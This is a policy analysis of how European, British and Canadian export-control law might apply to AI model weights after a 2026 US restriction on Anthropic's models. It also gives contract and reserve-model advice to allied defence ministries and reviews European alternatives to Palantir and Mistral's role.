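EU countries share *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. Its core is Annex I, a common list of items that companies need a licence to send outside the EU. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts more than 1,800 items on the list. Transfers between EU countries seldom need a licence.

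Adding an item to the EU's control list does not usually stop trade in it. In 2024 member states recorded about 133,000 authorisations and notifications and refused 487 exports. A general licence called EU001 covers exports to ten partners, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Norway and Iceland. It does not cover Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia or Turkey, which are in NATO but not the EU. If the EU listed model weights and let EU001 cover them, a French developer could send a model to Norway with little more than a registration, but would need a specific licence to send it to Turkey.

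Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 is a catch-all control that requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user. It applies when the national authority tells the exporter that the item may serve a listed purpose. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. In 16 member states, a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the licence requirement, according to the European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an information note on national measures. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland are not among them.

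The military part of Article 4 applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo and someone will build the item into listed military equipment or use it to make, test or maintain such equipment. A Spanish company would need a licence if its government told it that a customer in Myanmar planned to put its model into armed drones. Article 4 would not apply if the company sold the same model to the Norwegian army, because Norway is not under an arms embargo. It also would not apply if a general in Myanmar wanted the model only for writing speeches, because that use does not involve military equipment, though sanctions might stop the sale. Whether Article 4 covers China is open to dispute, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration by EU leaders and the regulation's definition of an arms embargo requires a formal decision.

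Articles 9 and 10 matter more for frontier models. Article 9 lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, whatever the destination, and the Commission then publishes the national list. Nineteen of the 27 member states have adopted such measures. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, explains that Article 10 lets other member states impose their own licence requirements on items in a published list. One government can therefore control model weights without waiting for the other 26, and others can follow without writing their own entries.

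Germany also has a power that resembles the American is-informed letter. Under section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the government can restrict a particular transaction to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests.

### Electronic transfer and remote use

Under the regulation, sending software or technology electronically to a place outside the EU is an export, so emailing model weights to Ankara counts. The definition also covers "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU, such as by giving a Turkish customer a link to download weights from a server in Lyon.

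Ordinary remote use is less clear. The Turkish customer sends prompts and reads answers but never receives the weights, so it seems that nobody has exported the model. But an answer containing controlled technology, such as details of how to build a listed item, could itself be an export.

The regulation's preamble calls for harmonised interpretations of transfers to a cloud. The industry association DigitalEurope (2021) asked the Commission to spell out who counts as the exporter when several companies handle one transfer. In 2024 the Commission and national officials were still discussing electronic transfers and the definition of "exporter". If they decided that remote use counts as making a model available, remote access to any listed model would need a licence even if the regulation did not change.

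### How Britain and Canada compare

After leaving the EU, Britain kept *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which the EU replaced in 2021. Its catch-all works in much the same way as the newer regulation's, with a British minister informing the exporter. However, the Export Control Joint Unit's *New dual use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021) confirms that the newer regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, so developers in Belfast and London work under different rules.

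In 2022 Britain widened its military export control. The control can now cover unlisted items for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of China and embargoed countries, even if nobody builds the items into a weapon. It takes effect once ministers tell the exporter that it applies. It could apply to an AI assistant that helps a general in one of those countries write speeches.

Canada's cabinet can add items to the country's Export Control List by order. Canada's catch-all control is narrower than the EU's and mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction. But the Canadian list has an unusual entry, item 5400, which covers American-origin goods and technology not listed elsewhere. It stops companies from using Canada to get round American controls, and a general permit covers exports to most destinations. If the Canadian government decided that an American developer's weights were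 American-origin technology, a Canadian firm might need a Canadian permit to export them. No public ruling applies item 5400 to a model, but it is still the closest thing in these three systems to an automatic link between American origin and allied export law, regardless of who bought the model first.

### Whether any list names model weights

The EU's latest common list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB, summarises the additions, which include chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits and some encryption libraries. None is an AI model. MLex's *EU's dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies* reported that the 2025 list had added AI processors, but those are hardware.

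National lists follow the same pattern. Finland controls the chips that train and run AI models, and the Netherlands controls the machines that make advanced chips. Germany's entries, which the Commission's note prints in full, range from quantum computers to heavy trucks for North Korea but don't mention model weights or remote access to a model. The British and Canadian lists don't appear to have an entry for weights either. The note refers to Sweden's list without reproducing it, so a Swedish exporter would need to check the annex to the national ordinance.

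A specialised model might still fall under an older entry. The EU, Britain and Canada all control certain software for breaking into computers. Latvia also lists spy-agency software built to secretly steal, wipe or alter data, according to the European Commission's note. A developer that trained a model only to break into networks would have to consider whether such entries apply. A general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws probably falls outside them, because nobody designed it specially for that purpose. The EU list also generally exempts software in the public domain, which helps developers that publish their weights.

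Anyone drafting a new export-control entry for model weights would have to decide how to classify them. Weights are not a program in the usual sense, since other software has to run them, and they are not quite the technical know-how that export lists call "technology". The US classed them as technology in its short-lived 2025 entry.

### How Wassenaar adds an item, and how states get round it

Most of the EU's common list comes from four international groups, of which the Wassenaar Arrangement is the most relevant to AI. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. A member proposes an entry with a technical description and usually a threshold, and national experts argue over the wording for much of the year. The members must then all agree at their annual meeting, normally in December, and each changes its own law afterwards. The groups' 2023 decisions became EU law only on 8 November 2024,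 by which time developers had replaced most of 2023's leading models.

A single objection can block a new entry. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Wassenaar was slow with software even before that. In 2013 its members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", but security researchers objected that the wording covered the tools they used to test networks and report flaws. The members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the United States did not implement its version until March 2022. A control on cyber-capable models would raise the same problem, because defenders and attackers ask a model many of the same questions.

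Like-minded states now agree on the wording of export controls informally and put it into their own laws, as they did for quantum computers. Germany controls machines with at least 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and an error rate below a set limit, but exempts exports to the EU001 partners. Britain, France and Canada adopted closely matching controls in 2024. The United States published its own that September and offered a licensing exemption to countries with equivalent rules.

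The EU then moved these controls into its common list. Until 2021, EU controls were based entirely on international decisions, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU compiling national export controls lists*. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the 2025 list included items that EU states had endorsed but the international groups could not unanimously agree on. Finland has since reported that the EU list replaced most of the entries on its national list.

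A Russian veto would therefore not protect a European developer from a control on model weights, because the allies can bypass it, as they did to control chips and quantum computers.

### From a Pentagon contract to allied law

An American purchase could influence allied export law in three ways. First, it could lead developers to build military versions of their models, which allied law would then treat as military items. The EU's common military list, on which member states base their own, already includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems. If the Pentagon's demand for models with fewer refusals encouraged a European ministry to order a similar model for its command posts, the supplier might need a military export licence to sell that version abroad.

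The licence would depend on what the European developer built. The Pentagon's purchase of a general-purpose model doesn't change how France classifies a French one. No allied government appears to have published a decision classifying a language model as a military item, so the wording of the list is the only evidence for this route.

A buyer's demands could also become conditions of an export licence. The Pentagon wants new models early, and American civilian contracts require suppliers to report serious problems. A licensing authority could ask for the same things before approving a model's export. European law already attaches some conditions to licences. For example, a company normally needs an internal compliance programme to get a global authorisation, which can cover many customers at once.

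The best evidence for this route comes from the United States. CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that the June controls on Anthropic turned voluntary review of new models into required oversight. Commerce did obtain promises from Anthropic about security and reporting when it lifted those controls, but no document links them to a Pentagon contract. Europe has a more basic obstacle, because an ordinary model needs no export licence that a government could attach conditions to.

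European governments can also get what such conditions would give them by other means. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. ENISA negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Finally, allies might copy an American export rule, as they have with other technologies. However, the American entry on model weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and no ally appears to have adopted a matching one. Washington has now deleted it, so allies no longer have an entry to copy. The June order on Anthropic would be hard to copy because Commerce did not publish it, and European politicians responded to it by calling for AI of their own.

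Even if allies did copy a future American rule, they would be following the Commerce Department. Linking their decision to procurement would require evidence that the Pentagon's contracts had shaped the rule. A shared argument could also link the two. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that AI companies spent years comparing their products to nuclear weapons, and that the Pentagon then used the comparison against Anthropic. An allied minister could use the same comparison to justify an export control, though none appears to have done so.

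### What earlier controls suggest

| | Cause | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | American police and spies feared losing the ability to read messages | Washington moved commercial encryption off its military list in 1996; Wassenaar members agreed a common limit for mass-market products in December 1998 | The members dropped that limit in December 2000 |
| Satellites, from 1999 | Congress believed American companies had helped China improve its rockets | Allies never matched the rule; a European satellite built without controlled American parts flew in 2005 | Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list in 2014 |
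| Chipmaking tools, 2023 | Washington wanted to slow China's production of advanced chips | Japan followed the October 2022 American rule after nine months and the Netherlands after eleven | Both countries adopted controls under their own laws |

In the encryption case, the Clinton administration tried to spread a rule through procurement. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, which scrambled phone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Federal agencies bought thousands of phones containing the chip, and officials hoped these purchases would make it the standard. Neither private customers nor the allies wanted it. Strong encryption was already available from foreign companies and in published code, so export controls mostly handicapped American sellers.

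The American rule on satellites pushed European industry away from American parts. The French company Alcatel removed components controlled under ITAR so that it could launch on Chinese rockets without US approval. The closest parallel today is the European reaction to the June suspension, although a satellite maker can replace a component much more easily than a ministry can replace the world's best cyber model.

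Export controls on chipmaking tools are the best evidence that allies sometimes follow. Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to join because companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron could have sold China what American firms no longer could. It also had leverage, since many foreign tools contain American technology. Dutch and Japanese officials had their own security concerns, and they wrote rules that did not name China. Defence procurement played no visible part in their decisions or in Washington's efforts to persuade them.

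Allies are less likely to match US export controls on models than on chipmaking tools. ASML's most advanced machines fill a large room and need its engineers to keep them running, while a thief can copy weights onto a few drives. Most of the strongest models are American, so a Dutch control on weights would close a much smaller gap than the Dutch control on machines did. Allies are also mainly customers for these models, so a Dutch official proposing controls on weights would have few exporters to restrain and might worry about giving Washington a reason to tighten its own rules.

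China is a harder problem for a common export control. CEPA expects Chinese models to match Fable 5 within months, and the German Marshall Fund article reports that the best of them can already do most of what it does. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, and an allied licence requirement can't withdraw weights that anyone can download.

A narrow control seems more likely in the next year or two than a general one based on model size. If a European developer built a model mainly for finding and exploiting software flaws, its government could restrict the model's export under Article 9 or an existing cyber entry, and other allies would probably understand why.

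### China, Paris and Manchester

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, from AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The EU has yet to distinguish between moving a model and using it remotely. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for later open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

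Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. An allied ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model can keep its copy, but the next version may be harder to get.

Some allies are pursuing safety agreements instead. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States and China did not sign.

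Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain may have the same difficulty reaching consensus as Wassenaar.

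The two texts could make an export control easier to write, although neither is one itself. A licensing authority that wants incident reports needs a definition of an incident, and governments that share test results might later accept them in licence applications.

### Whether allies should build a new regime

The German Marshall Fund article argues for a coalition of like-minded countries outside Wassenaar and similar groups, which need consensus among a broad membership and update their lists too slowly for models that change every few months. The article also points out that the United States can't control the whole supply chain alone, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make essential equipment and components. The coalition would agree on access, safety requirements and controls together. As a first step, the article suggests a transatlantic working group where governments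 could settle disputes like the one in June before they grow.

At a G7 summit in France around the time of the June order, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for something similar, an American-led coalition with binding rules. They know the technology well, but their companies would also benefit if smaller competitors found the rules expensive to follow.

The CEPA article makes the best case against controlling models in this way. It describes the prompt behind the June order as a request to "fix this code", which defenders make many times a day. A control that blocks such requests takes a tool away from the people who patch hospital networks, while attackers can turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If that is right, the control would do more damage if ten governments applied it than if only one did.

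Speed also has a drawback that the German Marshall Fund article doesn't address. Commerce withdrew its June order after 18 days, which took a decision by only one department. If allied governments had passed matching rules, each would have had to repeal its own.

*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, an essay in AI Frontiers (2026), proposes that middle powers such as France, Britain, Japan and Canada work together without waiting for Washington. They could align how they test models and monitor incidents, and buy jointly to gain bargaining power. This would leave them freer to disagree with the United States, but it wouldn't give them access to an American model that Washington withheld.

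Guaranteed access would be the coalition's most useful feature for an ally. Washington highly values Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chip tools, so those governments could ask for a promise of notice and continued service in return. A coalition that only added allied controls to American ones would increase its members' paperwork without making their supply more secure.

### Signs that a control is coming

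The European Commission is evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation, as it announced in June in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks changes may be needed to address emerging threats. The public consultation closed on 15 October. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that the Commission must send its main findings to the European Parliament and the Council. If those findings include a recommendation on AI models, that would be an early sign that EU controls will follow, though changing the regulation itself would probably take years.

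Other signs would leave much less time to prepare.

| What to watch for | Where it would appear | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's yearly update contains an entry for models | The draft, which came out in September in both 2025 and 2026 | About two months |
| A member state lists weights or remote access under Article 9 | The national gazette, then the EU's Official Journal | Weeks or months, depending on the country |
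| EU guidance treats remote use as "making available" | Commission guidelines for exporters | Possibly none, since the guidance would interpret existing law |
| Britain or Canada adds an entry | British notices to exporters; the *Canada Gazette* | Usually weeks |
| Washington lists weights again and exempts countries with matching rules | The *Federal Register* | Several months before allies could follow |

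France deserves particular attention because it is home to Mistral, one of the few European companies with its own general-purpose models, and has already used a ministerial order to control exports of quantum and chip technology. A French export control on model weights would matter more than one from a country with no developer to regulate.

Neither a new clause in a Pentagon contract nor a ban on an American supplier belongs in the table. The Clipper chip is the only case here in which Washington tried to use its purchases to spread a rule abroad, and the allies ignored it. An official who sees such a clause should check the supplier's other contracts and look elsewhere for news about export law.

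Some controls could be imposed without public warning, since a notice to one exporter under Article 4 or an order under the German act could remain private. A ministry outside the EU that relies on a European developer should therefore require the developer by contract to report any such notice or order, as far as the law allows.

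## How an allied buyer can protect itself

An allied ministry can get useful promises from an American supplier, but the supplier will break them if Washington orders it to stop supplying the ministry. The ministry therefore needs both a good contract and a way to keep working without that supplier.

An allied buyer has five main options, which it can combine. The costs below are relative because no ministry has published comparable figures, and the times are rough estimates.

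| Choice | Capability lost | Cost | Time to deploy | Risk it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with one American supplier | None at first | Lowest | None, if the system is already running | Only what the contract covers |
| Contract with several suppliers | Little, if each model does the task well | More licences, and separate tests for each model | Months, mostly for security approval | One company failing, withdrawing or changing its terms |
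| Hold the weights locally | None at first, then more with each new version the ministry doesn't get | Chips, power and engineers, plus the developer's price | Months, if the developer agrees at all | A sudden remote cut-off |
| Keep an open-weight model in reserve | None in normal use; some during an outage | Machines on standby and staff to test them | Weeks for a trial, months on a classified network | Losing the tasks that the reserve can do |
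| Buy a European system | About a fifth of what is needed after a year, by one German estimate | Probably highest, since the old system has to run alongside the new one | One year to several | American control of the platform, though perhaps not of the model or chips |

Having several suppliers helps less if they are all American. The Commerce Department's June order named only Anthropic's models, but a similar order could also cover OpenAI's and Google's. Holding the model weights is better protection, but the developers of the strongest models may refuse to provide them.

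Most ministries would probably get the best value by using an American model for daily work and keeping an open-weight model in reserve for the few tasks that can't wait. A European platform makes more sense for a country that objects to depending on Palantir itself or has to replace its command system anyway.

### Terms to ask for

A lawyer could turn the plain-language draft below into clauses. The deadlines are only suggestions.

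1. Notice: "You will tell us 90 days before you replace, retrain or withdraw a model we use, or change its filters or standing instructions. Urgent security fixes can go in at once, but you will tell us the same day. If a government orders you to restrict our service, you will tell us within 24 hours, unless the law forbids it."
2. Continued service: "If either of us ends this contract, you will keep the agreed version running for 12 months. You may stop sooner only if the law requires it, and only for the users and functions that the law covers."
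3. Replaceable models: "We can connect another company's model through a documented interface without your help. You may not change the model in our system without our written consent."
4. Data return: "Within 30 days of our request, you will return our data with its access labels, in an open format. You will include our prompts, agent instructions, logs and test results, and then delete your copies."
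5. Tested fallback: "Twice a year we will switch off the main model for a day and do an agreed list of tasks without it. You will help, and fix any fault on your side within 60 days."

The last sentence of the second term matters because companies tend to over-comply with bans. Under this term, commercial convenience would not justify dropping a model.

France is already working on something like the third term. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA, the French arms procurement agency, is reviewing its contract clauses. The DGA wants open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from the defence ministry's own AI agency. The Pentagon has also asked for documented interfaces, so a supplier that sells to both should find it hard to call the demand unreasonable.

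Buyers can easily forget to include prompts and agent instructions in the fourth term. If staff have spent a year tuning instructions for sorting drone reports and the buyer gets back only the reports, they will have to redo much of that work.

A ministry that buys a model through a platform company has a contract with that company but no commitment from the model's developer. Before the ministry signs, the platform company should have to obtain matching terms from the developer and show them to the ministry. Otherwise the platform company could owe the ministry 12 months of a service that it can no longer buy from the developer.

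### What a no-disable promise cannot do

Suppose a Danish ministry's contract has a no-disable clause, which says the supplier may never switch off its model. The Commerce Department then sends the supplier a letter requiring a licence for every foreign user, as it did in June. The supplier will almost certainly stop serving the ministry and risk a claim for damages in Denmark, because it would face criminal penalties in the United States if it continued.

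A Danish court can't issue an American export licence. It might award the ministry damages, but many contracts excuse a company that the law prevents from performing. The Pentagon's no-disable clause wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover allies.

The contract can still reduce the damage by requiring the supplier to apply for a licence the same day, refund the fees for the lost service and help to start the reserve. The ministry should also keep an up-to-date list of its users and their nationalities. When Commerce relaxed the June order, it first restored access for organisations named in an annex, so a ministry that can say exactly who uses a model might have a better chance of being named in one.

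Locally held weights would still work after such a letter, perhaps without updates or support, but whether the ministry could lawfully use them would depend on the wording of the order. Only the American government can remove this risk, by granting a licence in advance or promising not to restrict an ally without notice, and it could later revoke the licence or withdraw the promise.

### When a reserve pays for itself

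In this example, with invented figures, a ministry loses €0.2 million for each day its main model is unavailable. A reserve system costs €1 million a year. If the reserve could do all the lost work, it would pay for itself when the yearly chance of an outage exceeded:

yearly cost of the reserve ÷ cost of the outage

An 18-day outage, the length of the June suspension, would cost €0.2 million × 18 = €3.6 million. The reserve would be justified if the yearly chance of such an outage were at least 1 ÷ 3.6, or about 28%, which is roughly one every three and a half years. A 180-day outage, the time the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude, would cost €36 million, so a yearly chance of 1 ÷ 36, or about 3%, would be enough to justify the reserve. That is one outage every 36 years.

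The two risks also add up. If the ministry puts the yearly chance of a short outage at 10% and of a long one at 2%, its expected loss is:

(0.10 × 3.6) + (0.02 × 36) = €1.08 million

That is slightly more than the reserve costs, although neither risk alone would justify it. But if the reserve can do only 80% of the work, it saves about €0.86 million a year, which is less than it costs.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate reliably, because Washington has ordered a worldwide restriction on a frontier model only once. A ministry can instead start from the break-even rate and ask whether it is confident that a six-month loss will happen less than once in 36 years. If it isn't, it has a reason to pay for the reserve.

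The sum also gives every day the same cost. Staff might cope for a week by working late and then fall badly behind. An outage during a war could cause deaths, which the €0.2 million leaves out, and a serious quarrel with Washington may be more likely in a crisis than in a quiet year. The sum also leaves out the time to switch over, the cost of installing the reserve, and the chance that the same fault stops both systems. A reserve that runs on the main supplier's cloud would be a poor investment because a fault in that cloud could stop both.

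A reserve model has some value even when nothing goes wrong. The ministry can use it to check the main model's answers, and can bargain harder over the next contract if the supplier knows the ministry could switch.

### What allies have signed and what they plan

Several European governments have announced moves away from Palantir, but fewer have signed contracts to replace it.

| Buyer | Decision | Status in early December 2026 |
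|---|---|---|
| DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency | Replace Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company | Contract awarded; Palantir's contract still in force |
| BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency | Use ChapsVision | Media reports of a signed contract; no official confirmation |
| German armed forces | Introduce an AI data platform in 2027 | Plan, with a shortlist |
| French armed forces | Have a version of Arcadia ready for the field by mid-2027 | Plan, with the first contracts due by the end of 2026 |
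| Dutch armed forces | Find a European alternative within two years | Plan; officials are meeting suppliers |
| France and Germany together | Develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence | Political declaration |

The DGSI is the clearest case. It first turned to Palantir in 2016 because no French product could do the job. ChapsVision has since won both parts of a state contract covering several ministries (Journal du Net, *ChapsVision*, 2026). The first part is for collecting and cleaning material such as call recordings, satellite images and documents. The second is for linking people and events so that analysts can spot connections.

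Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June, four days after the American order on Anthropic's models, that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu* (Molle, 2026) quotes him warning about partners capable of "turning off the tap". But the DGSI had renewed Palantir's contract for three years the previous December. *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* (Landauro) reports that Palantir's tools will stay until ChapsVision's are ready, "to avoid a capability gap", and that the switch will probably take several years. By then the DGSI, which began looking for an alternative long ago, will have depended on Palantir for well over a decade.

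The German decision is less certain. Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) describes a signed and well-funded contract. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) notes that neither the BfV nor ChapsVision had confirmed it, and that the interior ministry said it does not focus on a particular manufacturer. Both reports appeared in May, before the June order, so it can't explain the choice. Nothing links either agency's decision to the Pentagon's contract terms.

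The best public account of what armed forces are doing is *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Germany's shortlist does not include Palantir. A person familiar with it told Reuters that the remaining products would not match Palantir's but should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year. Reuters doesn't say what the missing 20% is. Losing a convenient map display would matter little to Germany, but losing the ability to combine secret data from several countries would be serious.

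In September the German armed forces were still examining offers from 30 companies, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). One newer product is Clarity, made by the Munich company Helsing. *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026) describes it as finding military forces, installations and positions in large amounts of data and preparing that information for attacks on targets. Helsing has offered to deliver an early version to Germany's brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, but no order has been made public.

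La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reports that Thales built a competitor to Maven in five months and intends to bid for every layer of France's Arcadia programme. If that figure is right, writing a first version of the software takes less time than getting it approved, connected and trusted.

Arcadia has had more trouble becoming a European system. In July, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz named it as the starting point for their joint backbone, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September, internal notes showed that Berlin feared swapping an American dependency for a French one, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*. The programme then failed to win EU funding. *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (La Lettre, 2026) reports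 that it was considered too French, although the shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries.

Berlin's concern is reasonable, because the French government would probably have a say over exports of military command software such as Arcadia. A German buyer would need much the same contract from a French supplier as from an American one, although Paris has less history of suddenly restricting AI.

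Other allies, including Poland and Britain, have contracts with Palantir. NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had "yet to find anything" that combined such diverse data as flexibly. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, considers it reckless of European officials to move away from American products, according to *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

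Palantir has a better argument than Karp's. In *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026), the company says sovereignty should be judged by who controls the data, the decisions and the mission, rather than by the software supplier's nationality. NATO's Maven does well on that test because it runs on NATO's own servers. But the test leaves out who writes the updates and which government can forbid them, and the supplier's nationality matters a great deal for both.

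### What Mistral can supply

Replacing Palantir does not replace the language model inside its platform. ICDS (2026) divides AI into three layers: infrastructure and data, models, and applications. It argues that strategic autonomy requires control over all three or uninterrupted access to them. A ministry that had run Fable 5 in a French application in June would still have lost access to the model.

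Mistral, one of the companies behind Arcadia, is the most obvious European source of a model. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its services order Mistral's models and software. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the ministry has bought. Mistral also signed an aviation deal with Airbus in May, which the two companies have since extended to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). The Airbus deal gives no ministry a right to service.

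Mistral's latest large model, Large 4, is suitable as a reserve. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that organisations can run it on their own servers and that Mistral says it has advanced coding and cyber-defence capabilities. Before the release, Mistral said the model would be the strongest open-weight AI outside China (Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4*, 2026). By that description, Chinese open models are still ahead, and the best American models are ahead of those.

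A ministry should test Large 4 on its own tasks before relying on the company's ranking. It should also read the licence, because some earlier models that Mistral released for download required a separate agreement for commercial use.

### Whether Europe should build or adapt

European leaders disagree about whether the continent should keep trying to build frontier models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. He adds that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, argues that without European models, much of the money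 companies now spend on AI will flow to the United States.

On the other side, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora argue that the gains lie in using frontier AI rather than building it. On this view, a hospital or an army benefits from a good model wherever it comes from, and money spent trying to match the leading American developers could instead pay for applications that people use. A weaker European model would also put soldiers who had to rely on it at a disadvantage.

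Both camps have commercial interests. Mistral wants customers and plans to raise more capital, while companies that build applications want the best model at the lowest price. Their dispute is also mostly about the economy, whereas a defence ministry has a narrower problem.

Mensch's point about control is strong for defence, and the Pentagon made much the same point in its dispute with Anthropic. But his argument doesn't show that every ministry needs a European frontier model for every task. A model that is a year behind may be good enough for summarising maintenance reports but may not be for finding software flaws, where an attacker may have the newest model.

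A ministry can therefore adapt American models for most work and still want a European company to keep training large models. If none did, the ministry's reserve of open-weight models would have to come from American or Chinese developers, who could stop publishing their weights.

### How protection can weaken interoperability

A ministry that protects its own supply can make it harder to work with its allies. German army chief Lieutenant General Christian Freuding has asked whether different platforms will work together, according to InternetUA. If France uses Arcadia, Germany picks another product and the Netherlands combines several, each pair of countries needs a working connection, as does each country with NATO's Maven. Four different platforms would mean six connections to test, and eight would mean 28. Common standards reduce the work, but engineers still have to check each connection.

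A European product can avoid this problem. The German armed forces and parts of NATO already use SitaWare, from the Danish company Systematic. A newer supplier should have to show that its product can exchange data with SitaWare and Maven before a ministry pays for the full system.

Using several models can create disagreements inside one country's forces as well as between allies. The ministry can limit this by using one model for each shared task and keeping the others ready as replacements.

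Model weights held locally tend to become outdated, so a headquarters using last year's copy may get different answers than American staff using a newer version. A ministry that holds weights needs a secure place to keep them and a date for the next replacement.

An untested reserve model is riskier still, because staff would first use it with allies after the main model had failed. Allies might also refuse to connect to a network that runs a Chinese model, so the ministry should ask them in advance which reserve they would accept.

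Even an ally that stays with one American supplier faces some of this risk, because allies that share a model can all lose it at once, and the Pentagon may drop it while they are still under contract. The twice-yearly test should therefore include at least one partner, who can check that reports produced on the reserve arrive and make sense.
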